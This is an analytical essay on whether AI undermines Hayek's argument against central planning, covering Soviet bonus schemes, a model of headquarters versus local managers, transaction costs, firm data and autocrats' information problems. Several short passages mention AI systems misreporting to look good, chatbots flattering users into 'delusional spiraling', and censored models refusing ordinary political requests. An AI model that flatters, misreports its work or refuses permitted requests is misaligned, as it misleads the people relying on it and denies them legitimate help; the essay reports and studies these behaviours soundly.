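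Soviet reformers tried paying managers to be honest. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, analyzed a bonus formula in which the manager promises a level of output before the year begins. Say the ministry suggests 100 tractors. The manager earns 2,000 rubles for each tractor promised above 100 and 1,000 for each tractor made beyond the promise, but loses 3,000 for each tractor that falls short of it. For a factory that makes 120:

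| Promise | Bonus for promising more | Adjustment for actual output | Total, in rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +20,000 | 20,000 |
| 120 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 130 | 60,000 | −30,000 | 30,000 |

The manager earns the most in any one year by making an honest promise. But if the ministry suggests 120 the next year, the manager gets no bonus for the same output, and so still has the old reason to hide capacity.

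AI would make simple lies harder, because a planner could compare a manager's report with electricity use and machine logs. But the manager could also run the machines slowly so that the logs matched the false report. Tenants would also have a reason to leave the radiators on if they learned that this winter's heating use determines next winter's ration. So direct observation works best when people gain nothing by changing what the planner sees.

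Some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to report even for people who want to help. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge. Citing Hayek, the AI company Thinking Machines argued in July 2026 that central planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting." The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the company and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

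AI can learn skills that nobody can put into words. Polanyi thought driving was such a skill, and some cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts this but argues that judging people is different. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. One reader replied that predictions about what AI cannot do have often been wrong over the past decade. The reader has the better case here, since banks already use automated credit scores to make many lending decisions.

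AI could also help a planner estimate what consumers want. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) proposes using machine learning to forecast demand, which should work for goods whose use changes slowly, such as bread or electricity. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built simulations of real people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched those people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

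People answering a survey don't have to spend any money, though, and they often buy something other than what they said they would. A planner could get better evidence by offering goods at different prices in different towns and seeing what sold. This is a good answer to Goldstein and Salib for consumers, but it relies on a market in consumer goods, which Mises and Lange both expected a socialist economy to have.

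Experiments like this are harder with capital goods. In the tin example, the toy maker gave up its tin because the new price was higher than the tin was worth to it. State factories could bid for tin too, but their managers would be spending the state's money, and they would have little reason to hold back if they expected the state to cover their losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint and considered it a central weakness of socialist economies. The planner could pay managers out of profits and let factories that lose money close. The managers would then behave more like owners, but the planner would have handed them many of its decisions.

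Transformative AI might replace the human managers altogether. If AI systems ran the factories, a planner could inspect all their records and would not have to pay them to work hard. The systems might still mislead the planner if their training rewarded reports that merely looked good. But a planner can test and retrain an AI system in ways it cannot with a person, so replacing the managers is probably the best reason to expect AI to weaken the production side of Hayek's argument.

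### Discovering what nobody knows yet

Even if everyone reported honestly, a planner would still lack facts that nobody has. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that economists had misunderstood competition by assuming that everyone already knew which goods were worth making and how to make them cheaply. Competition is useful because it uncovers these facts, just as a race is worth holding only if we don't know who will win. Goldstein and Salib describe a stronger version, in which some information about what people want does not exist until they face real prices and choose.

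For example, according to the Cosmos Institute, Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, a Sony co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it became a huge success. A language model trained on that research would probably have advised against the launch.

But Morita overruled most of his own company, so the Walkman is also a case of one powerful person making a good decision. Pluralism mattered outside the company, because Sony did not need a ministry's permission and buyers could have refused the product. A Soviet inventor whose ministry rejected an idea usually had nowhere else to take it. A Soviet manager who stopped a production line to try something new risked missing the year's target.

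Lange noticed in 1967 that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He concluded that the state should plan long-term investment, because today's prices cannot show what people will want after the investment. Hayek used much the same fact to argue for competition. If nobody can know future demand, it is safer to have many investors make different guesses, since most failed guesses then hurt mainly the investors who made them.

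An AI planner could discover economic facts without market competition. It could test designs in simulation, pay for thousands of small trials and expand the ones that worked. But if one planner chose all the trials, its mistaken assumptions could affect every one of them. China's policy experiments had a version of this problem because most were in richer areas. A planner could reduce the danger by letting separate teams choose their own trials, but it would have to give up some control.

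Hayek admitted that competition uses a lot of resources, and that an economy could produce more if a computer held everything that anyone knew or could learn. He also acknowledged that nobody can test his theory directly in the cases that matter, because an observer would already have to know the facts that competition is supposed to discover. His evidence was that societies with competition had done better than those without it. That record is strong, but it comes from a time when no planner had capable AI.

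### Choosing what to maximize

No amount of data can settle what v should be in Kantorovich's formula. Kantorovich avoided the question by having planners fix the proportions in advance, such as three diapers for every towel, but someone still has to choose those proportions. A dictator cannot have a considered view on millions of products, and voters would disagree about them. Markets don't need a single answer because people spend their own money, but Shalizi objects that this gives the wishes of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor.

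Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute want AI to improve on this without a central planner. They propose competing AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much people benefit. For example, a gym would earn money when its members got fitter instead of when they forgot to cancel. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that an AI system would then have to define what is good for people. That worry is serious, but less so than under central planning, because people could switch intermediaries.

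A central planner's goals can do far more damage than its errors. In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, Acemoglu called "AI socialism" only a superficial answer to Hayek, partly because it ignores the danger of giving one authority so much power. He argues that the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, which killed about five million Ukrainians, resulted from Stalin's goals rather than a miscalculation. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, and better AI would have helped him find more.

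Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed on their own. In 2023 he worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate AI and that much of humanity might get its information from the same model. He therefore thinks governments may have to regulate AI companies to keep economic knowledge and power spread out, a conclusion many of Hayek's followers would reject. More companies now make leading models, but each still collects information from a very large number of users.

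## Does AI move decisions toward the center of organizations or away from it?

A company's headquarters faces a smaller version of the central planner's problem. A café manager knows the local customers better than the head office does, but the head office can see how all the cafés' decisions fit together. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modeled this trade-off mathematically and concluded that transformative AI favors moving more decisions to the center. They predict larger firms, industries dominated by fewer companies, and less freedom for local managers.

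### A model of headquarters and local managers

The simplest version has a headquarters and two managers who each run a café. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into improving the business, such as by learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list in advance everything a good manager should learn. Finally, they bargain over the income.

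Ownership matters because the owner has the decision rights, meaning the right to decide what happens to an asset when no contract or rule settles it. A manager who owns the café can keep running it if talks with headquarters fail. This fallback strengthens the manager's bargaining position, which gives them more reason to work hard.

The results depend on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. If λ is 1.5, extra effort is worth 50 percent more when one owner directs both cafés together.
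- α (alpha) is local autonomy. If α is 0.2, a manager's extra effort is worth only 20 percent as much without headquarters as with it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first assume, as Hayek did, that managers can't hand over their local knowledge, and that a café is useless to anyone who lacks that knowledge. If headquarters owns the cafés, the managers lose their fallback, and headquarters has no more reason to invest than if the managers owned them. Local ownership therefore always produces more in total.

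AI could change this by turning what managers know into data that headquarters can own along with the cafés. To see when central ownership then wins, suppose that one more hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when the manager works with headquarters and a single café. In the bargaining, each party receives the average of what it would add if the three joined the business in random order, a rule that economists call the Shapley value. There are six possible orders:

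| When the manager joins | Share of orders | Value of the hour if managers own the cafés | Value of the hour if headquarters owns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | $60 × α | $0 |
| After headquarters but before the other manager | 1/6 | $60 | $60 × λ |
| After both of the others | 1/3 | Same under either owner | Same under either owner |

Leaving out the last row, the manager earns 10 + 30α dollars for the hour under local ownership and 10λ dollars under central ownership. The manager has more reason to work under central ownership if 10λ > 10 + 30α, or:

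λ > 1 + 3α

With an α of 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. If λ is 2, the hour earns the manager $20 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership, because the manager gets a share of the gains from coordination. If λ is 1.5, the hour earns the manager only $15 under central ownership.

Central ownership produces more whenever λ is above the threshold, but it can produce more even when λ is below it. Once knowledge can move, headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, and that extra effort may be worth more than the effort the managers withhold.

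A larger company has another problem, which is that its headquarters can only keep track of so much. Suppose there are N managers, all alike, and headquarters can process information about K of their cafés. Central ownership then produces more if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

This is again sufficient but not necessary. With 11 managers and an α of 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as headquarters becomes able to process more:

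| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.82 |
| 5 | 2.73 |
| 11 | 1.24 |

Coordination would have to make effort almost seven times as valuable when K is 2, but only about a quarter more valuable when K is 11. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises K because it can read thousands of pages at once and search huge collections of records.

The fall is so steep partly because the model compares owning every café with owning none. A real company that could handle only two of the eleven cafés would buy just two. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in conference slides with the same title, describe information moving to the center more gradually as K grows.

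The slides also include a simpler version with one entrepreneur and a headquarters, in which either side could own everything once knowledge can be transferred. The better owner is the one whose effort responds more and matters more. AI that records local knowledge therefore makes central control possible, but it is better only if coordination or headquarters' effort is valuable enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real business. λ is probably high for a railway, where one late train delays many others, and much lower for cafés in different cities.

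They also accept that some decisions will stay local. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Laws may still require a human pilot or doctor. Local managers may also do better in turbulent periods, when a business has to react quickly to nearby events.

### Knowledge can also move outward

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model by the economist Avi Goldfarb, points out that headquarters has hard-to-record knowledge too. In a franchise, the head office often knows the most about marketing and suppliers, while a manual already covers many of the café manager's decisions. If AI can supply the head office's skills, the manager may no longer need the franchise.

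In the model, this would raise α. If managers could produce 80 percent of the value alone instead of 20 percent, the threshold with two managers would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can move outward, but expect the center to keep its advantage wherever decisions depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that once required a large organization. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. Platforms such as Shopify already give millions of small sellers access to payment systems, delivery and sales analysis. These sellers decide what to sell, but they depend on a platform that can change its fees or rules.

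Finally, he argues that AI may spread too quickly for headquarters to keep it to themselves. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. Goldfarb adds that wide access depends on several AI developers continuing to compete. But equal access to a model would not make everyone equally powerful, because a large company can afford to run many more copies of it.

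OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that one person with AI will build a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a sign of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization. Both can be right, because one person would make all the decisions inside such a company, but thousands of these companies might compete in markets that a few large firms now dominate.

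In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave another reason to expect centralization, citing studies in which teams of AI agents often did no better than a single strong agent. This suggested that even an economy run by AI would not divide its decisions among many systems. These results may change as AI systems get better at working together.

Even then, one company could run thousands of agents and choose all their goals, so dividing work among agents would not spread power across many owners. Its headquarters could use them to process far more information than before, which in the model makes central ownership more attractive.

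### Would AI agents favor markets over firms?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that markets have transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing a deal. A firm does a job itself when buying it from someone else would cost more.

AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe agents that compare thousands of offers, negotiate with many sellers at once and check whether each side has kept its promises. The researchers expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy from others. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also concludes that the most efficient size for a firm may shrink. It makes exceptions for businesses that have invested heavily in equipment or records that work with only one partner, because that partner could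 later demand a better deal.

But AI can also make firms cheaper to manage. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that firms have stayed limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and may avoid work, and that AI agents may have neither problem. They describe a model in which falling costs inside firms cause a sudden change from many specialized firms to a few giants that each operate in many industries.

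So the outcome depends on which costs fall more. Suppose a furniture maker needs a part that an outside supplier can produce for $90 and its own workshop can produce for $95. These made-up figures add the cost of dealing with the supplier or managing the workshop:

| Situation | Buy the part | Make the part | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $90 + $20 = $110 | $95 + $10 = $105 | Make |
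| AI mostly helps with outside deals | $90 + $5 = $95 | $95 + $5 = $100 | Buy |
| AI mostly helps with management | $90 + $10 = $100 | $95 + $1 = $96 | Make |

Lower transaction costs can also create problems. If AI lets everyone apply for hundreds of jobs, employers will have trouble finding the best candidates. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms may block customers' own agents and offer replacements that favor the platforms' own products. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers.

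The internet is a reason for caution about such predictions. Many economists expected easy online search to push all sellers of a product toward the same low price, but according to Shahidi and colleagues, that mostly didn't happen. AI agents could go further because they can negotiate as well as search, but a market where transactions are easy may still have a few powerful companies as intermediaries.

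### Evidence from firms

Some companies used computers to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to call in extra staff. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided which items each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite both companies to support their predictions.

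They also point to the decline of small retailers. Those with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Better information systems probably helped the large chains grow, but so did their ability to demand lower prices from suppliers.

Other computer systems have moved decisions outward. *The distinct effects of information technology and communication technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes tools that give people information from tools that help them communicate. A nurse with better diagnostic information can treat more patients without asking a doctor. Faster communication had the opposite effect on ambassadors, who once made major decisions alone because messages home took weeks and now receive instructions from the capital.

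They found the same pattern among American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more say over hiring, investment and new products when their firm used enterprise resource planning, software that combines records on orders, inventory and finances. Plant managers had less say when their firm had an internal communication network.

The effects were modest. According to Bloom and colleagues' 2013 working paper, a 20-point rise in the percentage of firms with the planning software would be associated with a 0.038 standard deviation increase in managers' autonomy. A similar rise in internal networks would reduce autonomy by 0.040 standard deviations. But Bloom and colleagues consider this substantial, because it would take a 38 percent increase in the share of employees with degrees to have about the same effect as the software. The result was stronger when they used distance from Walldorf,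 the German home of the software company SAP, as an instrument for adopting the software.

AI can move decisions toward the center of an organization or away from it. A café manager can use it to forecast next week's demand, and the head office can use it to read every café's sales records and send out instructions. Its effect on managers' autonomy will therefore depend on how each company chooses to use it.

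Direct evidence on how AI affects workers' autonomy is still scarce. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms, which found that firms cut layers of management after adopting AI. But fewer layers could mean either that workers decide more for themselves or that top managers control them more directly. The effect could also reverse over time. In the theoretical model of *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), managers supervise fewer people at first, for example because less skilled workers pass more problems up to them. They supervise more later, once AI can handle most of those problems.

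There is better evidence on whether large firms are taking over their industries. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) measures AI adoption by the share of job ads that ask for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, the biggest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI adoption grew one standard deviation faster. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3.

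They argue that large firms benefit first because these firms can best afford the fixed cost of adopting AI. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back customers. In their model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI, and they estimate that about 18 percent of American firms use it now.

This result counts against the prediction that AI will concentrate industries, at least so far. The measure could miss small firms that buy AI subscriptions but never advertise for AI skills. Firooz and colleagues also found that markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose more in AI-adopting industries in both periods. Large sellers may therefore keep their power over prices even if their market share stops growing.

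AI also seems to be helping people start firms. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American industries where people often use AI for their tasks with industries where they rarely do, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Startup formation rose 20 percent more in the industries that could use AI heavily. The new firms there had about 25 percent fewer employees each, and more of them appeared in places with little venture capital.

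Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that business applications from one-person firms have also risen, by more than 20 percent since early 2025. However, the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) counted 534,947 business applications in September 2026 and projected that only 29,022 of them, or about 5 percent, would lead to a firm with employees within a year. A boom in tiny firms can therefore happen without large firms losing much power.

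Some evidence fits the prediction that firms will grow larger. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 American firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by roughly 10 percent after adopting it, while firms that spent little showed no significant change. AI may have caused this growth, or firms that were already expanding may have been more willing to spend on AI. In Britain, the Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, found that a firm's size predicts AI adoption better than its productivity does, and warned that AI may widen the gap between large and small businesses.

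*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 percent of surveyed firms saw no impact from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that two-thirds of the American firms that use AI rely on it only to help with tasks, and that job cuts are rare, at 2 percent. These figures describe AI that assists workers, so they are limited evidence about what will happen if AI can replace a café manager entirely. The fading link with concentration is therefore good evidence about the present, but a weak reason to dismiss the model's predictions about transformative AI.

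### How far does the model extend to states?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think their results matter for whole economies and for politics. Goldfarb doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. He adds that if it did, his own arguments would imply that AI could bring a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism."

The model's treatment of knowledge applies fairly well to governments. It matches Ahmed and Stasavage's account of early councils, which rulers needed less once officials could measure the harvest. In China, a central ministry that could read every local record as soon as it was written would have less reason to leave decisions to regional governments.

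The idea that central ownership produces more is much harder to apply to a state. In the model, headquarters and the managers choose the owner together and have every reason to pick the most productive arrangement. A company normally has to buy a café at a price the café's owner will accept, but a ruler can take it without paying. A state may therefore centralize even when this makes the country poorer.

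The managers' bargaining power also depends on protections that citizens may not have. A manager who gets a bad deal can sue the company or work for another one. Citizens can leave only if another country will admit them, and they can win in court only if the government obeys its judges. Competition also protects customers. If Mrs. Fields had sent bad instructions to its stores, people could have bought cookies elsewhere, but a national planner's mistakes would affect every store in the country.

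The model also assumes that coordinating any two assets brings the same gain. That is reasonable for two cafés in one chain, but a café and a steel mill have few decisions to coordinate. Even if a planner could process everything, λ would still have to exceed about 1.2 to meet the model's condition when α is 0.2 and the number of managers is very large. Few unrelated businesses would become 20 percent more productive by sharing an owner. The model therefore gives more support to large firms within an industry than to one planner for the whole economy.

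An economy of large, centralized firms could still have pluralistic politics, as long as courts and voters can hold firms and the government to account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that such an economy would make this harder. Bigger firms can spend more on lobbying, and the companies that run AI systems could influence what people read and hear about politics. If local knowledge loses its value, people may also have less reason to get the education that helps them take part in public life.

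## Would AI help autocrats learn the truth and correct mistakes?

Soviet factory managers had reasons to hide how much their factories could produce. People who fear their ruler also hide what they think of him and how badly his policies are working. AI might help an autocrat learn these things, but the public benefits only if he has a reason to act on them.

### Why feared rulers hear less of the truth

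The economist Ronald Wintrobe wrote in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so a ruler who gains power over his subjects also has more reason to feel insecure. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. When Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for it and some of their delegates begged him to sing at dinner, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

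Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader, seems to have had no idea how unpopular he was. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd that his own officials had assembled in Bucharest, and people jeered him. He was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, use a simple model to show what a cheering crowd is worth as evidence:

chance that the ruler is popular, given cheering = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

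Here p is the chance, before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular, and q is the chance that people who dislike him will cheer anyway. Suppose p is 40 percent. If repression is mild and q is 25 percent, the chance that he is popular rises to 73 percent once people cheer. If repression is harsh and q is 90 percent, it rises only to 43 percent. He can then call out the security forces, which is costly and may be unnecessary, or trust the crowd and risk losing power.

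Repression does not always make the ruler in this model less secure. A very repressive ruler has security forces ready and can use them against every crowd, while a moderately repressive one may hold back, hoping the crowd won't overthrow him, and lose power. Elections that the ruler manages but doesn't completely control also help him, because a win discourages his opponents. The dilemma is therefore better at explaining why autocrats misjudge the public than at predicting how long they will last.

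### The Great Leap famine

Bad information can do far more harm to the public than to the ruler. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, but Mao stayed in power until he died in 1976. The government blamed local leaders, whose inflated harvest reports had led it to take too much grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found this explanation incomplete. Even after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept enough grain for about 2,300 calories per person a day, almost three times what they estimate people needed to survive.

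The grain was in the wrong places, and death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person. Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set quotas. It decided in advance how much to take from each region, based on past harvests, and aimed to leave peasants just enough to keep working. Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year, and harvests fall 15 percent below expectations everywhere:

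| Kilograms per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 220 |
| Quota, set in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 255 | 187 |
| Left to eat | 155 | 167 |

The fertile region ends up with less food because the state takes its full quota from a smaller harvest. This rigid system explains an estimated 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Political radicalism, which led some provinces to hand over more grain, explains about 16 percent, according to a separate estimate.

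Grain quotas were rigid partly because news of a bad harvest reached the capital slowly, so better information would have saved lives. Meng and colleagues reconstructed the harvests decades later from weather, land and population data. A government with satellite images and AI could make a similar estimate before any grain left the village.

But Mao also rejected warnings that did reach him. In July 1959 his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticizing the Great Leap. Mao dismissed Peng and started a campaign against other critics. That autumn the state took an even larger share of the harvest. The government did not begin a systematic response to the famine until the summer of 1960, and it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside only in 1961.

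The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores it can lose the next election. Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain ruled India. Independent India has had serious food shortages but no famine on that scale.

Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin point to hunger deaths under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders of Sen can reply that these democracies did not function well, but if every famine counts as proof of that, Sen's claim becomes true by definition. Markets may also deserve some of the credit for preventing famine. According to Meng and colleagues, more than 60 percent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, and those countries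 had no free elections either.

Sen thought democracies were much worse at dealing with persistent hunger than with famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared normal death rates in India and China. They estimated that India's higher rate caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's entire famine. A free press and elections seem to work best against sudden disasters that make news.

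### What voters can and can't correct

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the most important question about a political system was how people could remove bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view, voters do not have to know which policy is best, because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. The losers accept the result because they may win next time, and a new government can reverse its predecessor's policies. Public pressure can also change policy between elections. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives the example of Massachusetts, which restricted police use of face recognition after people objected that it was racially biased.

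Voters may also know more together than any of them does alone. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved this for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose three voters each have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly:

- All three are right: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432

The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98 percent of the time.

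This result, known as the jury theorem, requires voters to be right more often than not. If each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. Voters must also judge independently, because those who all copy one newspaper are no more reliable than that newspaper. A hundred advisers add little to an autocrat's judgment if they all try to guess what he wants to hear.

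Real voters often don't meet these conditions. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though it estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Polarization makes voters less willing to punish their own side. In survey experiments by Graham and Svolik (2020), only a small fraction of Americans would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred if that candidate behaved undemocratically.

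Democracies can also be slow, as many were when Covid-19 began to spread in early 2020. China's response to the pandemic shows that centralized decisions can be fast but also harmful. The country had built an online system for reporting diseases, but officials in Wuhan punished a doctor who warned about the new virus, and continued to report no new cases until local political meetings were over. Once Beijing took charge, it imposed strict lockdowns that kept infections low. But it stuck to this policy long after the virus had become too contagious to contain, and lifted most restrictions only in December 2022, after protests in several cities.

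### Can more data make up for fear?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. In the twentieth century nobody could process all of a country's information in one place, so spreading decisions among many people worked better. Harari argues that because machine learning improves with more data, concentrating information could now become an autocracy's greatest advantage. A state that pooled the medical records and DNA of a billion people could develop better medicine than a country that protected privacy. Von Knebel agrees and considers better information processing the democratic advantage most likely to disappear.

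Medical data is a favorable example for Harari because people can't change their DNA to please the government, whereas they can change what they say, and officials can change what they report. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI trained on data distorted in this way will repeat a ruler's mistaken beliefs back to him. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, for example, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and some of those people later fell back into poverty. AI systems in democracies can be biased too, but people who discover that a hiring algorithm discriminates against them can protest openly.

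The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem." Yang tested it by scoring ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a Chinese company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. AI censorship was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people say what they really think, according to Yang's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Training the AI on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a lot.

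The Twitter result suggests that autocrats can partly avoid the problem by training AI on what people write in freer countries. Today's language models already learn from text from around the world, so they probably depend less on censored posts than the system Yang tested. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the activist Nathan Law (2026) doubts that foreign data is enough, because people inside China keep inventing coded expressions that rarely appear abroad. Human censors in China still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

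### Would an AI adviser tell a ruler the truth?

China requires companies to censor the AI they offer the public. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains that, in practice, developers must remove politically sensitive training data and block prohibited answers. A ruler could order a less censored model for his own use. This would be easier if most of the censorship comes from blocking answers, because developers can remove a filter, than if it comes from removing training data, because a model can't report facts it never learned.

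Missing data clearly has some effect. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and freedom. But training data may matter less in today's chatbots. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) reports that the political scientist Jennifer Pan and a colleague found more censorship in Chinese models even when the models answered in English, where their sources should have been more varied. If filters and later training cause most of the censorship, the government could probably make a franker version for its leaders fairly easily.

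AI censorship of the public could still deprive those leaders of useful information. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse to help organize people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. But they also refused some requests that only criticized the government. China's censors have often left such criticism online, partly because it can expose corrupt local officials. Companies have less reason to be selective, since the government may punish them for allowing too much but probably not for blocking too much.

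An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it lacks a minister's reasons to lie. But it may learn to flatter, because companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings and people often prefer answers that agree with them. CyberPeace (2026) describes research on "delusional spiraling," in which a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, the user becomes more confident, and the chatbot agrees again. A ruler used to obedience may prefer a flattering model, and engineers with careers and families to protect have a reason to build one.

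### AI that watches local officials

Automated monitoring can already give a central government information that local officials would rather hide. China's cities used to report their own air pollution, and officials had a reason to understate it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that when the central government installed monitors that sent it readings automatically, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by about 35 percent. The monitors didn't use advanced AI, but this is some of the best evidence that an autocracy can use technology to get around dishonest officials.

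The monitoring worked because the central government wanted the truth and controlled the equipment. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on Zero Trust, an AI system that looked for corruption by comparing government records, including those on officials' bank accounts and property. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, but several local governments had stopped using it.

Officials can also misuse a system to hide a problem. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red so they couldn't travel to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses this case to argue that better AI will not solve the problem while officials have reasons to manipulate the data. The pollution monitors show that this is too pessimistic for things a sensor can measure directly, but the argument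 is stronger for public opinion or an official's loyalty.

### AI and voters' judgment

AI can also change what voters believe, for better or worse. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that cares only about winning would still have a reason to use those methods.

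Even an accurate chatbot could weaken the pooling of judgments that Condorcet described. Suppose all 101 voters, each right 60 percent of the time, begin following a single chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time. Each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 percent to 90 percent because everyone now makes the same mistakes. Goldstein and Salib expect this benefit of voting to shrink for another reason: technology may make individual predictions so accurate that pooling them adds little.

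### Knowing about a mistake and having a reason to fix it

AI mainly supplies knowledge, and a ruler still needs a reason to use it. Autocrats have some reasons to fix problems, such as protecting tax revenue and avoiding revolts. AI should therefore help them most when local officials are hiding something the ruler wants to stop, such as pollution or false harvest reports. It will help much less when the ruler is responsible for the mistake or benefits from it. For example, Peng wrote to Mao that the Great Leap was failing, and Mao punished him for it.

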